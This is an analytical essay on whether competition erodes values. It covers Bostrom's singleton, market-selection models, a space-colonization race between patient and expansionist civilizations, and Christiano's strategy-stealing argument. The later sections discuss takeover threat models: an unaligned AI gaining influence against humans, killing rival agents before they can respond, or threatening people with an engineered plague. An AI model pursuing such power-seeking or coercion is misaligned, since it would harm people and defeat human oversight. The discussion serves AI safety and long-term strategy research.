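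His remaining reason is free-riding. Suppose a million people would each give 1 percent of their income if that ensured that conscious and playful beings still existed in the distant future. One person's gift would hardly affect the outcome, so everyone leaves it to the others and nobody gives. Free-riding threatens only what people want for the world at large. It doesn't threaten what they do for their own enjoyment, such as playing the violin, because they can't leave that to someone else.

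### What a singleton could be

A singleton can take forms other than a world government. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules, and a moral code whose followers favor one another so strongly that everyone else has reason to join. A world government would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach. A singleton could contain many different societies, as a liberal state does.

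A singleton would still have to control competition within its borders. A ruler who depends on generals and officials, for example, has to keep them loyal, and an ambitious official can win support by promising faster growth. Bostrom therefore expects a stable singleton to tax some kinds of agents more than others, and perhaps to ban the most dangerous. Hanson doubts that a government could control distant colonists for long. Bostrom would give every colonist a basic desire to obey the singleton's fundamental laws and to pass that desire on, and he would postpone large-scale colonization until this could be done reliably.

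The obvious danger is that the singleton might be a bad one. When a state fails today, its people can sometimes leave, and other countries can intervene or set a better example. None of this would be possible under a bad world regime, and surveillance and mind control might let it last forever. Trying to create a singleton by force could also start a war. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that one will eventually form, but he treats what to do now as a separate question. Even if value erosion is a real danger, pushing for world government could be more dangerous.

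### Giving up before losing

Selection normally takes many generations. Bostrom points out that foresight can produce the same results sooner, because a power that expects its rivals to overtake it may cut back on activities that use a lot of resources long before that happens. The world would then look as if selection had already finished, although no rival had pulled ahead and nobody had died out.

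How soon leaders change course depends on how far ahead they look and how fast they expect others to grow. Few governments would respond to a decline that takes thousands of years, as it might at modern economic growth rates. If digital populations doubled every day, the same decline would take months, and leaders who waited for clear evidence might act too late.

The pressure should be greatest on powers that still have a chance of winning. A power that is certain to lose whatever it does may as well enjoy what it has. But two equal powers might both give up their parks and theaters because each expects the other to do so. They would then have the same shares as before, without the things they cared about. If both were mistaken about the other, reliable information about what the other was doing could prevent this. It would not help against a rival that really was growing faster.

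Companies already use this reasoning. In *AI Governance*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2022) recalls the notes Mark Zuckerberg prepared for an appearance before Congress. If anyone proposed breaking up Facebook, Zuckerberg planned to answer that this would strengthen Chinese companies. His argument implied that the United States should accept less competition at home because of competition abroad. It also served Facebook's interests, and warnings about foreign rivals will often come from people who would gain if others believed them.

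Some of these cuts would be harder to undo than others. A city can reopen its theaters, but if an upload handed over its conscious faculties, there might be no one left who wanted to restore them.

### How the less efficient could survive a war

Bostrom also describes how eudaemonic agents might survive an open struggle for resources. When two kinds of plant compete for the same ground, ecologists expect the less efficient kind to die out. Bostrom doubts that this would hold for agents who can form alliances. A war would probably not set all the eudaemonic agents against everyone else. Both kinds could belong to the same coalition, and coalitions would compete for members.

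Human alliances are unreliable because members can change sides. More advanced agents might be able to inspect one another's minds and commit themselves permanently. Suppose two coalitions each have 45 percent of the world's military strength, and unaligned eudaemonic agents have the other 10 percent. Either coalition would win with their help, so both have reason to offer generous terms, even if eudaemonic agents use their resources less efficiently than anyone else. The eudaemonic agents who join the winning side could then be safe forever, because the coalition would still be bound by the agreement after it no longer needed their help.

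For this to work, the commitments must bind the strong members as well as the weak. Otherwise, the winners could expel an ally they no longer needed, however loyal it had been. Eudaemonic agents must also bargain while they still have something to offer, so those who foresee defeat could look for allies early instead of cutting back. Agents that want to spare humans might be able to do the same.

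Bostrom does not recommend this route, because many agents would choose the wrong side, the fighting would waste resources, and a doomsday weapon could kill everyone. A winning coalition that kept the peace permanently would be a kind of singleton, so he would rather create a singleton without the war. Still, the possibility weakens the case that values which reduce efficiency must disappear, since less efficient agents can survive if others need them when the lasting rules are made.

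### Later versions

In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a section of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) argues that the owners of capital in an unregulated economy would give digital workers whichever moods made them most productive, since those moods would be easy to adjust. Surveys find that most people today are fairly happy, averaging 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, but Bostrom warns against applying this to minds that others can edit. The digital economy could be close to paradise if joyful eagerness makes for the best work, but it could be worse than having no such workers at all if anxious concentration does. The result might be suffering on a huge scale, whereas the 2004 scenarios mostly concern the loss of good things. Bostrom therefore sees great value in keeping someone able to intervene.

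Hanson is less troubled by such a future. In remarks reproduced in *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group guide to the book, he asks people to study their likely descendants' lives before disowning them, noting that foragers disapproved of farmers, and farmers of industrial society. In the discussion below the guide, he adds that poor uploads could live without pain, hunger or sickness. Another participant replied that minds indifferent to pleasant surroundings would still outcompete those that found them distracting. Hanson's advice is a fair warning against mistaking unfamiliar lives for bad ones, but it does not help with the first scenario, in which nobody would exist to have a point of view.

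Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) brought the idea to a wider audience by applying it to arms races, sweatshops, cancer and much else. Alexander argues that things are not already worse because resources are sometimes plentiful, bodies can take only so much, companies and politicians have to please customers and voters, and people can coordinate. He expects technology to weaken the first three constraints and to advance faster than people's ability to coordinate. For example, a coffee grower who can use robots to pick the beans no longer has to offer wages that people will accept. Alexander is much more confident than Bostrom that the default outcome is bad, though his examples mainly show that such traps exist and give little evidence of how often people escape them.

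Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, called this process value erosion. He began with the familiar worry that AI developers in a race will cut corners on safety, and extended it to anything people value that conflicts with performance, such as privacy and relative equality. Competition erodes a value in this way only if the conflict is real. Carmakers advertise safety because buyers will pay for it, so competition makes cars safer.

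In the later chapter, Dafoe answers the objection that centuries of competition have left people better off. He says life did not obviously improve after farming spread, and the gains since the industrial revolution may have come because machines made human labor more valuable and states needed educated and cooperative citizens. AI could end both conditions. Because he expects erosion to be gradual, he thinks governments may find it easier to notice and manage than a sudden catastrophe, although they may also keep putting off a response. They would have less time if competitors began to give up their values in anticipation.

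## The reply that patient agents can expand first and spend later, 1992 to 2019

Bostrom's far-sighted powers give up their parks and theaters because they expect rivals to overtake them, but they can still want them. They might compete as hard as everyone else for now and spend resources on what they care about once the competition ends. If this works, agents with very different final values could grow almost equally fast, and selection would barely favor some values over others. Economists worked out much of this reasoning for savers in a market before anyone applied it to space.

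### Which preferences survive in a market

Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, modeled a population that grows until its environment can support no more people. In their model, natural selection leaves only the preferences with the highest fitness. People with these preferences act as if they were adding up well-being per person over all generations, weighting every generation equally. Competition for subsistence can therefore favor concern for the distant future. Collins writes in *Natural selection and saving* that Hansson and Stuart also suggest harsh environments select for a stronger preference for saving.

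Markets can shift wealth from one kind of person to another without any births or deaths. In a 1992 model that Blume and Easley summarize, traders follow fixed rules for how much to save and which assets to buy. If one trader's share of wealth grows faster on average than anyone else's, that trader eventually owns everything. The best rule is to save at least as large a fraction of wealth as anyone else and to spread the savings over possible events in proportion to their true probabilities. A rational trader whose tastes lead to a different rule can lose to someone who has no good reason for following a better one.

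Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, let traders choose their savings according to their own preferences. They found that only the traders' discount factors and beliefs determine who survives if markets are complete, meaning that people can bet on, or insure against, every possible event. A discount factor is the weight someone gives to satisfaction next year relative to this year, so a patient person's is close to 1.

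Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, combine the two in a survival index. For events that repeat independently, like coin tosses, a trader with discount factor β has the index

s = log β − I

where I measures the error in the trader's beliefs. If p is the true probability of an outcome and q is the probability the trader gives it, I is the sum of p log(p/q) over all outcomes. It is zero for a trader who is exactly right and positive for everyone else. Anyone whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, meaning that their consumption falls toward zero.

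Suppose Ana is saving for a children's hospital and Ben for a larger yacht. Ana's discount factor is 0.99 and Ben's is 0.98. Under a standard assumption about how satisfaction rises with spending, Ana spends 1 percent of her wealth each year and Ben spends 2 percent. If both forecast correctly, Ben's wealth relative to Ana's falls by about 1 percent a year. If they start with equal wealth, he has 36 percent as much as she does after a century and about 0.004 percent after a thousand years. The numbers would be the same if they swapped goals.

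Mistaken beliefs can cancel out Ana's advantage. Suppose she and Ben also bet on a fair coin every year, and Ana overestimates the chance of heads.

| Saver | Discount factor | Believed chance of heads | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, if her belief is correct | 0.99 | 50 percent | −0.010 |
| Ana, if she is slightly wrong | 0.99 | 55 percent | −0.015 |
| Ben | 0.98 | 50 percent | −0.020 |
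| Ana, if she is badly wrong | 0.99 | 60 percent | −0.030 |

Ana still wins if she puts the chance of heads at 55 percent, and market prices then come to reflect her mistake. At 60 percent she loses to Ben. Her error outweighs her patience above about 57 percent.

Selection in this model acts on patience and accuracy, and the index has no term for what a saver eventually wants to buy. But Ana keeps her lead only by spending slowly, so she cannot build her hospital whenever she likes. A third saver who was equally accurate but spent half a percent a year would overtake her. If the competition never ended and there were always someone more patient, she would have to put off the hospital forever to keep her share, so expanding first and spending later works only if the competition ends.

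Payments to owners can bankrupt a firm even without a more patient rival. Blume and Easley describe a result by Dutta and Radner about firms that maximize the expected value of their dividends, with later dividends counting for less. These firms pay out so much that their reserves never rise above a certain level, so a run of losses almost surely bankrupts them eventually. Firms that hold more back have some chance of lasting forever.

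A year before the space paper, Hanson applied the economists' results to our descendants in a mailing-list message, *Evolved Preferences* (Hanson 1997). Hanson expected sexual reproduction to favor shorter time horizons than asexual copying does, and foresaw a future of "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians", meaning agents that copy themselves and revise their beliefs by the rules of probability. The colonists in the 1998 model closely resemble these agents because they have unlimited patience for investments that keep up with the frontier.

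### Where the market result fails

The result depends on traders being able to bet against people who are wrong. In an example by Blume and Easley, two traders start with equal wealth and can buy only one asset. One knows that it doubles their money, while the other believes that it triples their money and so saves more. By the tenth period, the trader who is right has only about 2.5 percent of their combined wealth. If they could bet directly on the return, the optimist would lose those bets, and the optimist's share of the wealth would eventually shrink toward zero.

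Real markets are never complete, so this is a serious limitation. Coury and Sciubba (2006), in *Belief heterogeneity and survival in incomplete markets*, found that when markets are incomplete, a range of beliefs survives regardless of the traders' discount factors. Likewise, if no one could profit from its mistake, a civilization that overestimated the value of distant galaxies might save more and expand faster than one that valued them correctly.

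Growth creates a problem that matters more for the erosion argument. The 2006 result assumes that there is an upper limit to the economy's total resources. In an economy that grows forever, it also matters how quickly people become satisfied. Let δ measure this, with δ near 1 for someone who values a tenth hospital almost as much as the first, and lower for someone who soon has enough. If the economy grows at rate g, the survival index becomes

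s + δg

Suppose both savers forecast correctly, the economy grows at 3 percent a year, and δ is 0 for Ana and 0.5 for Ben. Ana's index is still −0.010, but Ben's rises to about −0.005, so he overtakes her despite being less patient. Ana saves less because she expects to be richer later, when more money will add little to what she cares about, whereas Ben's wants grow with his wealth. In a growing economy, selection can therefore act on final values after all, by favoring those that always call for more. A person who wants one good hospital may not mind being overtaken, because she can still afford it.

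These models also leave out theft and war, since they assume that traders live forever, never change their preferences, and lose property only by spending it or losing a bet. Bostrom had given reasons to doubt that eudaemonic agents would live under such conditions. The economics supports spending later only if agents can keep both their goals and their property.

### Racing first and building later

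In a thought experiment from 2012, two advanced civilizations live near each other and begin to colonize an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into homes for many people with rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible, and they create much less happiness, or even misery. If the Locusts inevitably took nearly everything, little could be done about the loss. If the two divided the universe evenly without waste, the result could be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had it all.

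The Eudaimonians can do almost as well as the Locusts by behaving like them at first. They send out probes at nearly the highest possible speed, build more wherever they land, and use the resources to create good lives only after reaching the most distant accessible galaxies. Their probes have to carry instructions for this last step, which the Locusts' probes can leave out.

These instructions could add very little mass. Any fast probe needs an AI system, maps of the stars and a vast store of technical knowledge, perhaps many exabytes in all (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). The instructions might increase this by one part in a billion. They could specify what to build, or direct the probe to obey orders sent later from behind the frontier. Since engines, fuel, shielding and factories would weigh far more than the data, the instructions might slow the probe by only one part in a trillion.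 Over 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall 0.01 light-years behind the Locusts and, traveling at close to the speed of light, would arrive less than four days after them.

A four-day delay would be much smaller than the delays caused by chance events, such as collisions with meteorites or unusually wide gaps between stars. In the worked example of Hanson's frontier, by contrast, a lineage that kept 10 percent of its resources for purposes other than expansion fell about 490 light-years behind over a distance only a hundred-thousandth as long. The difference comes from when the lineage spends the resources.

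If space went on forever, even a lag of one trillionth would eventually let the Locusts surround their rivals. If the two civilizations started 10 light-years apart, the Locusts would be a trillion light-years ahead after traveling a trillion trillion light-years, although they might leave their rivals a region billions of light-years across. But the universe is expanding, and distant galaxies recede faster than nearby ones. In Sandberg's calculations, even a probe traveling at the speed of light could never reach galaxies now more than about 15 billion light-years away. The race to expand therefore has an end, unlike Ana's saving race.

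The Eudaimonians also have to keep their goals during the journey. Suppose a probe carries three copies of its instructions and corrects any copy that differs from the other two. If each copy had an independent one-in-a-million chance of an error at a particular place, the chance that at least two were wrong there would be about three in a trillion. Comparing copies would not prevent the drift that worried Bostrom, in which agents change their minds as they learn.

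Deferral also limits how much of the universe the Eudaimonians burn. Locusts stranded behind the frontier might take whole solar systems apart to build rockets with a tiny chance of catching up, or turn clusters of galaxies into telescopes to send advice to the front. The Eudaimonians would do such things only while the territory they expected to gain was worth more than what they burned. Early on, they can gain a lot because each colony can have many descendants. As the reachable universe fills up, extra speed gains them less and less, and they would have no reason to burn the last systems they reached.

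### How much patience and control it takes

In a response to the thought experiment, the author, apparently Hanson, agrees that deferral can work under two conditions. The patient agents must control a large fraction of the competitors at the initial frontier, and they must use an oasis only after the frontier has moved too far ahead for this to affect the race. They could then control a large fraction of the resources the race had not used up, but he says this would take great foresight and self-control. An obvious reply is that designing a probe with self-control is a different problem from finding a human that patient.

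The condition about the initial frontier is harder to answer, because deferral only preserves a starting share. If Eudaimonians launched 1 percent of the first probes and Locusts launched the rest, the Eudaimonians would end up with roughly 1 percent of the territory even if they were perfectly patient. Who launches the first probes depends on politics at home. A skeptic might say that nobody would pay to create happiness in a distant galaxy with nothing to gain from it, but few people would be eager to pay for Locusts either. Probes that later build something of value could also offer their backers defense, scientific knowledge or, within our own galaxy, shipments of material.

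Colonists who stop racing must also be able to defend what they hold. If star systems were easy to capture, their owners would have to keep putting resources into weapons, and so would still be competing. Sandberg assumes that claimed resources are safe, because defenders able to convert matter into energy could destroy a system instead of surrendering it, and the invader would have wasted the resources it used to attack. But Eudaimonians who had already filled the system with happy people would be less willing to make this threat. They would therefore have reason to delay filling a system until the danger of attack had passed, or to use its resources quickly before anyone came to take them. Hurrying would rule out plans such as storing energy for trillions of years until a colder universe made computing more efficient.

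The probes themselves might also suffer during the race. A probe running out of energy might experience something like starvation, and there would be a great many probes. But most of a probe's mass would be fuel, shielding and machinery, which leaves little room for minds compared with a star system built to hold them. Unless the race were extremely wasteful, what happened after it would probably matter far more.

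### What extra speed costs

Selection has less time to act if colonists cross the universe in a few long flights, as Armstrong and Sandberg proposed in 2013. Sandberg notes that their plan did not aim for the highest speed, so rivals might choose to travel faster. They would then have to decide how much of the universe is worth burning to arrive first.

To accelerate a probe of mass m takes kinetic energy of

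E = (γ − 1)mc²

where c is the speed of light and γ equals 1 divided by the square root of 1 − v²/c². At everyday speeds, doubling the speed takes four times the energy. Near the speed of light, the energy rises much faster, while the speed barely changes.

| Speed | Kinetic energy, relative to 0.9c | Time to travel 10 billion light-years, ignoring cosmic expansion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9c | 1 | 11.11 billion years |
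| 0.99c | 4.7 | 10.10 billion years |
| 0.999c | 16.5 | 10.01 billion years |
| 0.9999c | 54 | 10.001 billion years |

Reaching 0.99c takes about 4.7 times as much energy as reaching 0.9c, for 10 percent more speed. Reaching 0.999c takes 3.5 times as much energy as reaching 0.99c, for less than 1 percent more speed. A probe also needs fuel to brake. With a perfect rocket, it must weigh about 4 times as much as its cargo to stop from 0.87c, and 20 times as much to stop from 0.995c. Less efficient rockets need far more fuel.

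In a race, though, a small gain in speed can be decisive. A probe at 0.999c arrives about 90 million years before one at 0.99c, which is enough time to claim a galaxy. Sandberg calculates that over a billion light-years, waiting a year is worthwhile if it increases speed by one part in a billion. Colonists who start slightly late can therefore catch up if they find a tiny increase in speed, but their rivals have the same incentive to look for one.

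Such a race could use enormous energy and still leave most of the universe intact. By Sandberg's figures, the mass and energy of one solar system could send about 500 billion tonnes of probes at 0.96c toward each of the million billion stars in a supercluster. The width of the region that colonists must harvest to fuel a given number of probes grows only with the cube root of γ. To raise γ from about 2 to 100 million, far beyond the speeds in the table, they would need a region about 464 times as wide. That region would still be small compared with the reachable universe if they launched a limited number of probes.

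Radiation and dust would probably stop anyone from going that fast. Even below those limits, the fastest probe might not arrive first. A commenter on *Relativistic Colonization* pointed out that a probe traveling straight at 0.99c could beat one that swings from star to star at 0.999c. A detour of 1 percent would cancel the faster probe's advantage. The post's author replied that some routes might need no detour, if a probe could collect enough gas and dust on the way. These physical limits make waste on the scale of whole galaxies unlikely, unless competitors keep finding ways to use more fuel to improve their chance of arriving first.

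### Why selection might favor patience over selfishness

In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano extended the argument about expanding first and spending later from space colonists to competition in general. He began with two reasons why the future might go well. People who want good lives for themselves might bargain their way to a good world, or altruists might use their share of influence to create one. Christiano argued that evolution doesn't favor self-interest at all, whereas many people expect competition to eliminate altruism and leave only the first reason.

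Suppose one agent wants to fill the universe with happy people, while another wants to fill it with copies of itself. If the first began by making people happy, the second could take over everything else. The first would do better to gather resources too, or work with others to stop its rival, and use what it had won later. Any agent that cares about the distant future and can plan for it has reason to survive, expand and defend itself, so selection would not favor one such agent's goals over another's.

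Evolution has not worked this way so far, and *Why might the future be good?* gives two explanations. Animals act on drives such as hunger and lust rather than planning backwards from a goal centuries away, so selection could make them expand only by giving them drives that lead to expansion. Human organizations have a similar weakness. Those that value growth for its own sake grow aggressively, while others find it hard to use expansion as a means to their goals without compromising what they stand for.

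The other explanation is that people cannot pass on their values reliably. A foundation meant to last for generations has to hire new staff, and its goals drift toward those of the people available to hire. Machines might remove both obstacles, since their makers could build them to plan far ahead and give the next generation exactly the values they chose.

Christiano therefore expected selection to favor patience. Patient investors earn higher returns. Parents who care about the future may have more children to influence it, and political groups that care about the next century will work to shape it while others try to win today's disputes. The people with the most influence over the world in a thousand years would be those who care today about what happens then. Christiano thought that humanity's long-term wishes were mostly altruistic, and that a future shaped by them might be 10 times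 worse than an ideal one, but probably not 1,000 times worse.

The argument that selection for patience would favor altruism is much weaker than the argument about expansion. A patient Locust also cares about the distant future, and selection for patience would not remove it. How many altruists remained would depend on how many patient altruists there were at the start, so a small group of patient fanatics could matter a great deal. Selection for patience would also work against many ordinary human wishes. An agent that wants concert halls in distant galaxies can expand first and build them later, but someone who wants to play music with friends every evening cannot put that off for a billion years, and would grow more slowly as a result.

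A commenter also questioned whether people would build planning systems with stable, altruistic values before much more selection had taken place, and said such systems might be less efficient than less principled rivals. Christiano agreed that values could change in important ways during the transition to machine intelligence, and put the chance that people would handle this well at more than 50 percent but less than 90. Christiano thought a rival that couldn't reason about the future would be weak in the long run. It could still win if it first did something irreversible, such as killing everyone else.

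### Copying a rival's strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano asks whether people with well-behaved AI systems could compete successfully with an unaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with theirs. He supposes that humans control 99 percent of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1 percent, and asks whether humans could expect to decide how at least 99 percent of the universe's resources are eventually used.

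The case for this rests on symmetry, an argument Christiano credits to the researcher Jessica Taylor. The humans divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI does, each should expect to end up with as much influence as the AI, so the humans together should expect to keep 99 percent. A group can match the AI by copying its methods. For instance, if the AI makes money by trading, the group's own AI can trade in the same way and put the profit in the group's account.

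Strategy-stealing gets its name from a proof about certain games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy, and both would win, which is impossible. There is no such proof for politics and war, but Christiano thought copying plausible enough there to be a sensible starting assumption, and useful because it draws attention to the ways it could fail. Carlsmith later questioned whether agents with different values can copy one another's expansion equally well.

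The humans need only flexible influence, which they can use for whatever they later decide they want. This is deferral again, and it also lets people secure resources before working out what they value. But the need for flexibility makes copying harder, because an AI that already knows its goal can choose resources that serve only that goal.

A group's size also affects which strategies it can copy. If an agent does well by working only with others who share its values, a majority can do the same, but a minority cannot copy a majority whose members favor one another. In a world that was 99 percent Locusts, symmetry would therefore not guarantee that Eudaimonians kept even their 1 percent.

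The argument also assumes that the total to be divided is fixed. Suppose that two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second, with each winning a share equal to its share of the fuel burned. A player who burns a while its rival burns b ends up with

(0.5 − a) + a/(a + b)

If both want to end up with as much as possible, each does best by burning 0.25 of a galaxy. They then split the second galaxy equally and end up with 0.75 galaxies each, although they could have had 1 each by agreeing not to race. Copying keeps their shares equal but does not stop them from burning a quarter of the two galaxies.

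The shares are no longer equal if one player is a Locust that cares only about winning new territory, because it burns its whole half. The patient player could match it and win half the second galaxy, but would then have only 0.5 in total. It does better by burning about 0.21 and accepting 29 percent of the second galaxy, which leaves it with 0.59. By Sandberg's account, extra fuel makes probes arrive earlier until both sides' probes reach a common speed limit. The patient player's disadvantage in winning territory would therefore be small only if both players could reach that limit with little fuel and gained little from launching extra probes.

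### Christiano's list of ways copying could fail

Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail, and gives a rough judgment of most of them.

| What could go wrong | Example | Christiano's view in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | People can build capable AIs, but only ones that want something else | Most important |
| Drift between generations | Later generations want different things | A lesser worry, partly because future generations may be wiser |
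| Misaligned institutions | Effective organizations pursue easily measured targets | Real, but less worrying than AI alignment |
| Human fragility | An AI threatens people with an engineered plague | People could survive in storage, in an extreme case |
| Fragility to persuasion | A rival manipulates the person whose wishes an AI follows | Isolation would help, but people may refuse it |
| Unequal persuasion | A simple ideology spreads more easily than subtle values | More important than fragility |
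| Bargaining | A minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half | Could be serious, but no strong view |
| Recklessness | Some agents accept risks of extinction that others avoid | Probably not a big problem |
| Coordination | AIs with clearly stated goals merge their efforts more easily | Probably not a big problem |
| Simulations | Civilizations also have influence through simulated worlds | Strange, but no obvious reason for copying to fail |
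| Other preferences | People spend resources on the present | Mostly a one-time advantage for the AI |

Several of these failures come from caring about something a rival can damage. Suppose that 99 percent of agents want a flourishing world and 1 percent don't mind if it is destroyed. The minority can demand half of everything and threaten to destroy the world if the majority refuses. The majority can't make an equivalent threat, because the minority has less to lose. Patience doesn't help, because the majority still cares about the world during the race even if it postpones all its spending.

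A small group might also attack before anyone can copy its strategy. An AI with 1 percent of the world's resources could try to kill the agents who hold the other 99 percent, especially if they did not know it existed. The symmetry argument works best when neither side can eliminate the other, or when the majority can see an attack coming and respond in kind.

Spending on the present is the most direct exception to deferral. If the AI puts all of its 1 percent into influencing the future, while humans put in only a tenth of their 99 percent, the AI makes about 9 percent of the total investment and might end up with a similar share of the influence. Christiano regarded this mostly as a one-time advantage, and suggested that a majority could recover some of it by taxing savers. But a ninefold increase in the AI's share would be a large loss to anyone who cares about how the whole universe is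 used, and the AI would keep gaining if people kept spending a larger fraction of their income than it did.

People could reduce the loss by postponing luxuries, as Ana postponed her hospital. But they cannot postpone food and shelter, because anyone who went without them would die before the race ended.

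## Whether some values expand faster than others, 2023 to 2026

Deferral lets an agent keep up with its rivals only if it can do whatever they do until the race ends, and some values may rule out some of those actions. In *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (2023), Jim Buhler argues that some values suit expansion better than others and that, other things being equal, the best-suited values should be over-represented among the agents that end up with the most territory. For example, an agent that wants to spread for its own sake should colonize faster than one that hates causing "space pollution". Buhler considers this trivially true but is unsure how strong the effect would be.

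### Selection within a civilization and between civilizations

Within a civilization, the people, firms or AIs whose values favor expansion may gain control of more and more resources, as at Hanson's frontier. Selection can also happen between civilizations, if the more expansionist ones claim more of the universe.

Buhler expects selection within a civilization, if nothing stops it, to be much stronger than selection between civilizations, because it has more opportunities to act. Hanson and colleagues estimated in 2021 that an expanding civilization would control between 100,000 and 10 million galaxies before it had neighbors on all sides. Its colonists could compete with one another throughout that expansion, whereas two civilizations may divide the space between them only once.

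Even that one contest may be close. A commenter pointed out that if a mildly ambitious civilization can travel at close to the speed of light, a fanatical one cannot go much faster. Suppose two civilizations a billion light-years apart start spreading toward each other, one at 99 percent of the speed of light and the other at 99.9 percent. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, the slower one gets 49.8 percent of the distance between them. If it starts 100 million years earlier, it gets 54.7 percent, so an early start can matter more than a stronger wish to expand.

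Values would matter more if some civilizations refused to take a step that others took. Another commenter compared the highest level of technology to a mountain summit. Nobody knows how many paths lead there. If there are many, a civilization that objects to one can choose another. But if the only path involves creating programs that suffer, civilizations that refuse to create them will never catch up with those that do.

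Buhler suggests that selection within a civilization could be stronger than it looks, because advanced AI might speed it up and the freedom to hold almost any values may not last. Hanson calls the present a "dream time" because many people are now rich enough to believe nearly anything without suffering for it. Agents struggling to keep up in a race for space would not have that freedom. Buhler considers deferral the best reason to expect weak selection, but he doesn't find the argument conclusive.

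One commenter thought selection between civilizations would be extremely weak and selection within them fairly weak, because strong selection needs many different agents competing for a long time. The people now trying to control advanced AI seem only somewhat more grasping than average, and even that could change if, say, the US government took over their projects. Buhler replied that the race for space has not begun, so we should not expect to see its effects yet. He imagined some colonists who will expand only if it is safe and others who will expand whatever the risk. If they run separate projects, the reckless colonists should expand faster. If the cautious ones join the reckless project to reform it, they slow it down, and only those who don't press hard for safety keep their places. Selection could plausibly begin this way, but the competition would have to last a long time, which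 the commenter doubted.

### What locking in values would stop

Lock-in happens when a civilization fixes its values so that later generations cannot change them. If this happened before competition had favored expansionist values, it would end selection within the civilization. Some colonies might still grow faster than others, but they would all have the same values. Only selection between civilizations would remain, because lock-in here would not affect the values of alien civilizations.

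Assadi describes how AI could make this possible. If AI systems whose goals never drifted did most of the work, made the most important decisions and enforced the laws, they could keep a civilization's values as they were when people chose those goals. Medicine that stopped aging might have a similar but weaker effect, because leaders would no longer die of old age and leave power to successors who disagreed with them.

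Lock-in preserves the values of whoever is in power at the time, so if it came after a long period of competition, it could make the results permanent. Suppose half of a civilization's leaders care about the welfare of strangers when competition begins, and only a tenth do after a thousand years. A lock-in at that point would keep the share at a tenth. Lock-in could also preserve values that selection did not shape. If people lost control of an AI whose goals they had not intended, those goals might be unrelated to what had helped its makers survive.

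### Whether expansionist civilizations will dominate

After Carlsmith's 2025 talk, a listener raised the possibility that a civilization that locked in gentle values might meet aliens that had not. Carlsmith agreed that the gentle civilization would probably lose to a fully developed civilization of power-seekers, or get drawn into an arms race. He doubts that they will meet, because he thinks the simplest explanation for why we see no sign of aliens is that life is extremely rare.

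Hanson and colleagues are more confident that expansionist civilizations exist, partly because humanity seems to have appeared early in the history of the universe. If such civilizations will soon fill space and prevent new ones from arising, a civilization like ours could only have appeared early. Critics reply that similar reasoning also counts against the scenario. If expansionist civilizations are going to fill the universe for billions of years, most observers who ever live will belong to one, and it would be surprising that we don't. Weighing these arguments requires knowing how likely the scenario seemed before we took our own date into account, and the critics don't think anyone knows that.

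They also object that the scenario depends on at least five assumptions. Civilizations must appear at a steeply increasing rate, expand at close to the highest possible speed, last indefinitely, visibly change the space they control, and keep new civilizations from arising there. If each assumption independently had a 70 percent chance of being true, the whole scenario would have about a 17 percent chance.

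Selection clearly favors speed and survival, but it may not favor the other traits. A civilization that expects to meet others might do better to stay inconspicuous and leave them room, since both can gain from coexistence but not from a long war. The most widespread civilizations might then be ones that coexist well with others. These criticisms weaken the detailed scenario more than they weaken Buhler's thesis. The critics accept that fast, lasting civilizations would eventually fill far more space than others, but think there may be no such civilizations.

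### Races that a bargain could end

In his talk, Carlsmith asks whether good values might lose because of what they require. He sets aside two problems that people often confuse with this one. The first is that he expects AIs to outcompete biological humans at almost all work. Human values wouldn't have to lose as a result, because AIs could earn and defend resources for people who were unable to do so themselves, just as a hired guard protects sleeping children because their parents care about them. The second is that it may be harder to build an AI that pursues good goals than one that pursues bad ones. Carlsmith supposes that engineers have removed this extra difficulty.

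In some races, every party, whatever its values, ends up worse off than it would under an agreement available to all of them. For example, two countries may build huge arsenals out of fear of each other, although both would rather have small ones and spend the money on something else. Because everyone would gain by stopping, Carlsmith is optimistic that better technology will help the parties coordinate. He thinks Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* does not distinguish clearly enough between such races and competition that favors bad values even when nothing is wasted.

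Bargains can fail even when both sides would gain from them. In Assadi's example, two countries agree that one of them has a 60 percent chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by giving that country 60 percent of what is in dispute, but it would then be stronger and could demand the rest. The two sides might build a machine to enforce the treaty, if each could trust that the other had not tampered with it. A 2015 programming contest showed how hard that trust could be to establish. The winner wrote innocent-looking inspection software that would accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead.

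Locusts are a harder case, because they don't want the waste to stop. Carlsmith compares them with a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible, and so loses material whenever a galaxy burns. In the earlier example of two players who each own half a galaxy and compete for another, an agreement not to race leaves each with 1 galaxy instead of 0.75. A paperclip maximizer would accept that agreement, but a locust would refuse it because it wants to burn the fuel the agreement saves. Setting a good example would not help either, since a locust would take whatever its rival left.

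How far this rules out a deal depends on what the locusts want. If they wanted to consume as much matter as possible and didn't mind when, others could offer them some territory to consume in return for leaving the rest alone, which both sides might prefer to a war. If they cared about speed itself, or liked building weapons, as Carlsmith supposes, others would have little to offer them.

### Which disadvantages deferral removes

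Carlsmith imagines locusts that burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster. Deferral cannot make up for this, because nobody can later use a galaxy they have already burned. If a probe travelling at 90 percent of the speed of light went 1 percent faster, it would reach a galaxy a million light-years away about 11,000 years sooner. But no amount of energy could make a probe go 1 percent faster if it was already moving at more than 99.01 percent of the speed of light. If Sandberg is right that colonists can reach very high speeds with a tiny fraction of their resources, locusts would gain little by burning the rest.

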